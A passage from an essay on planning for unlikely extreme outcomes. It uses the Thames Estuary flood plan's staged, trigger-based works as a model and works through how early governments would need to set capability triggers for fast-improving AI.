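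The Environment Agency handled an extreme scenario better in its 2012 plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The scenario shaped the plan without anyone having to agree on how likely it was. The agency planned for a rise in sea level of about 90 centimetres by 2100 and also considered an extreme rise of roughly twice that. Building for the extreme at once would have been very expensive, so the agency set out a sequence of larger and larger works. It monitors the estuary so that it can bring them forward if the water rises faster than expected.

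Of these practices, the IPCC's separate statement and the Thames plan do the most to keep unlikely outcomes in view. The IPCC statement describes what the central estimate leaves out, and the Thames plan ties a response to it. A set of plausible scenarios includes only the surprises that make a good story, while a reasonable worst case excludes the rarest versions of an event by definition. *AI 2027* describes one severe future vividly but does little to keep others in view.

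A Thames-style plan for AI would need triggers far enough below the danger level to leave time to prepare. Suppose a government needs nine months to put stronger defences in place, and the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months. The ability will double 2.5 times while the government prepares, so the trigger has to be set at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time halves, the ability doubles five times, and the trigger has to be set at 1/32 of that level. Flood planners have decades between the first warning and the flood, but AI could pass the trigger and the danger level in the same week. The government would therefore also need some defences in place before any trigger was reached.
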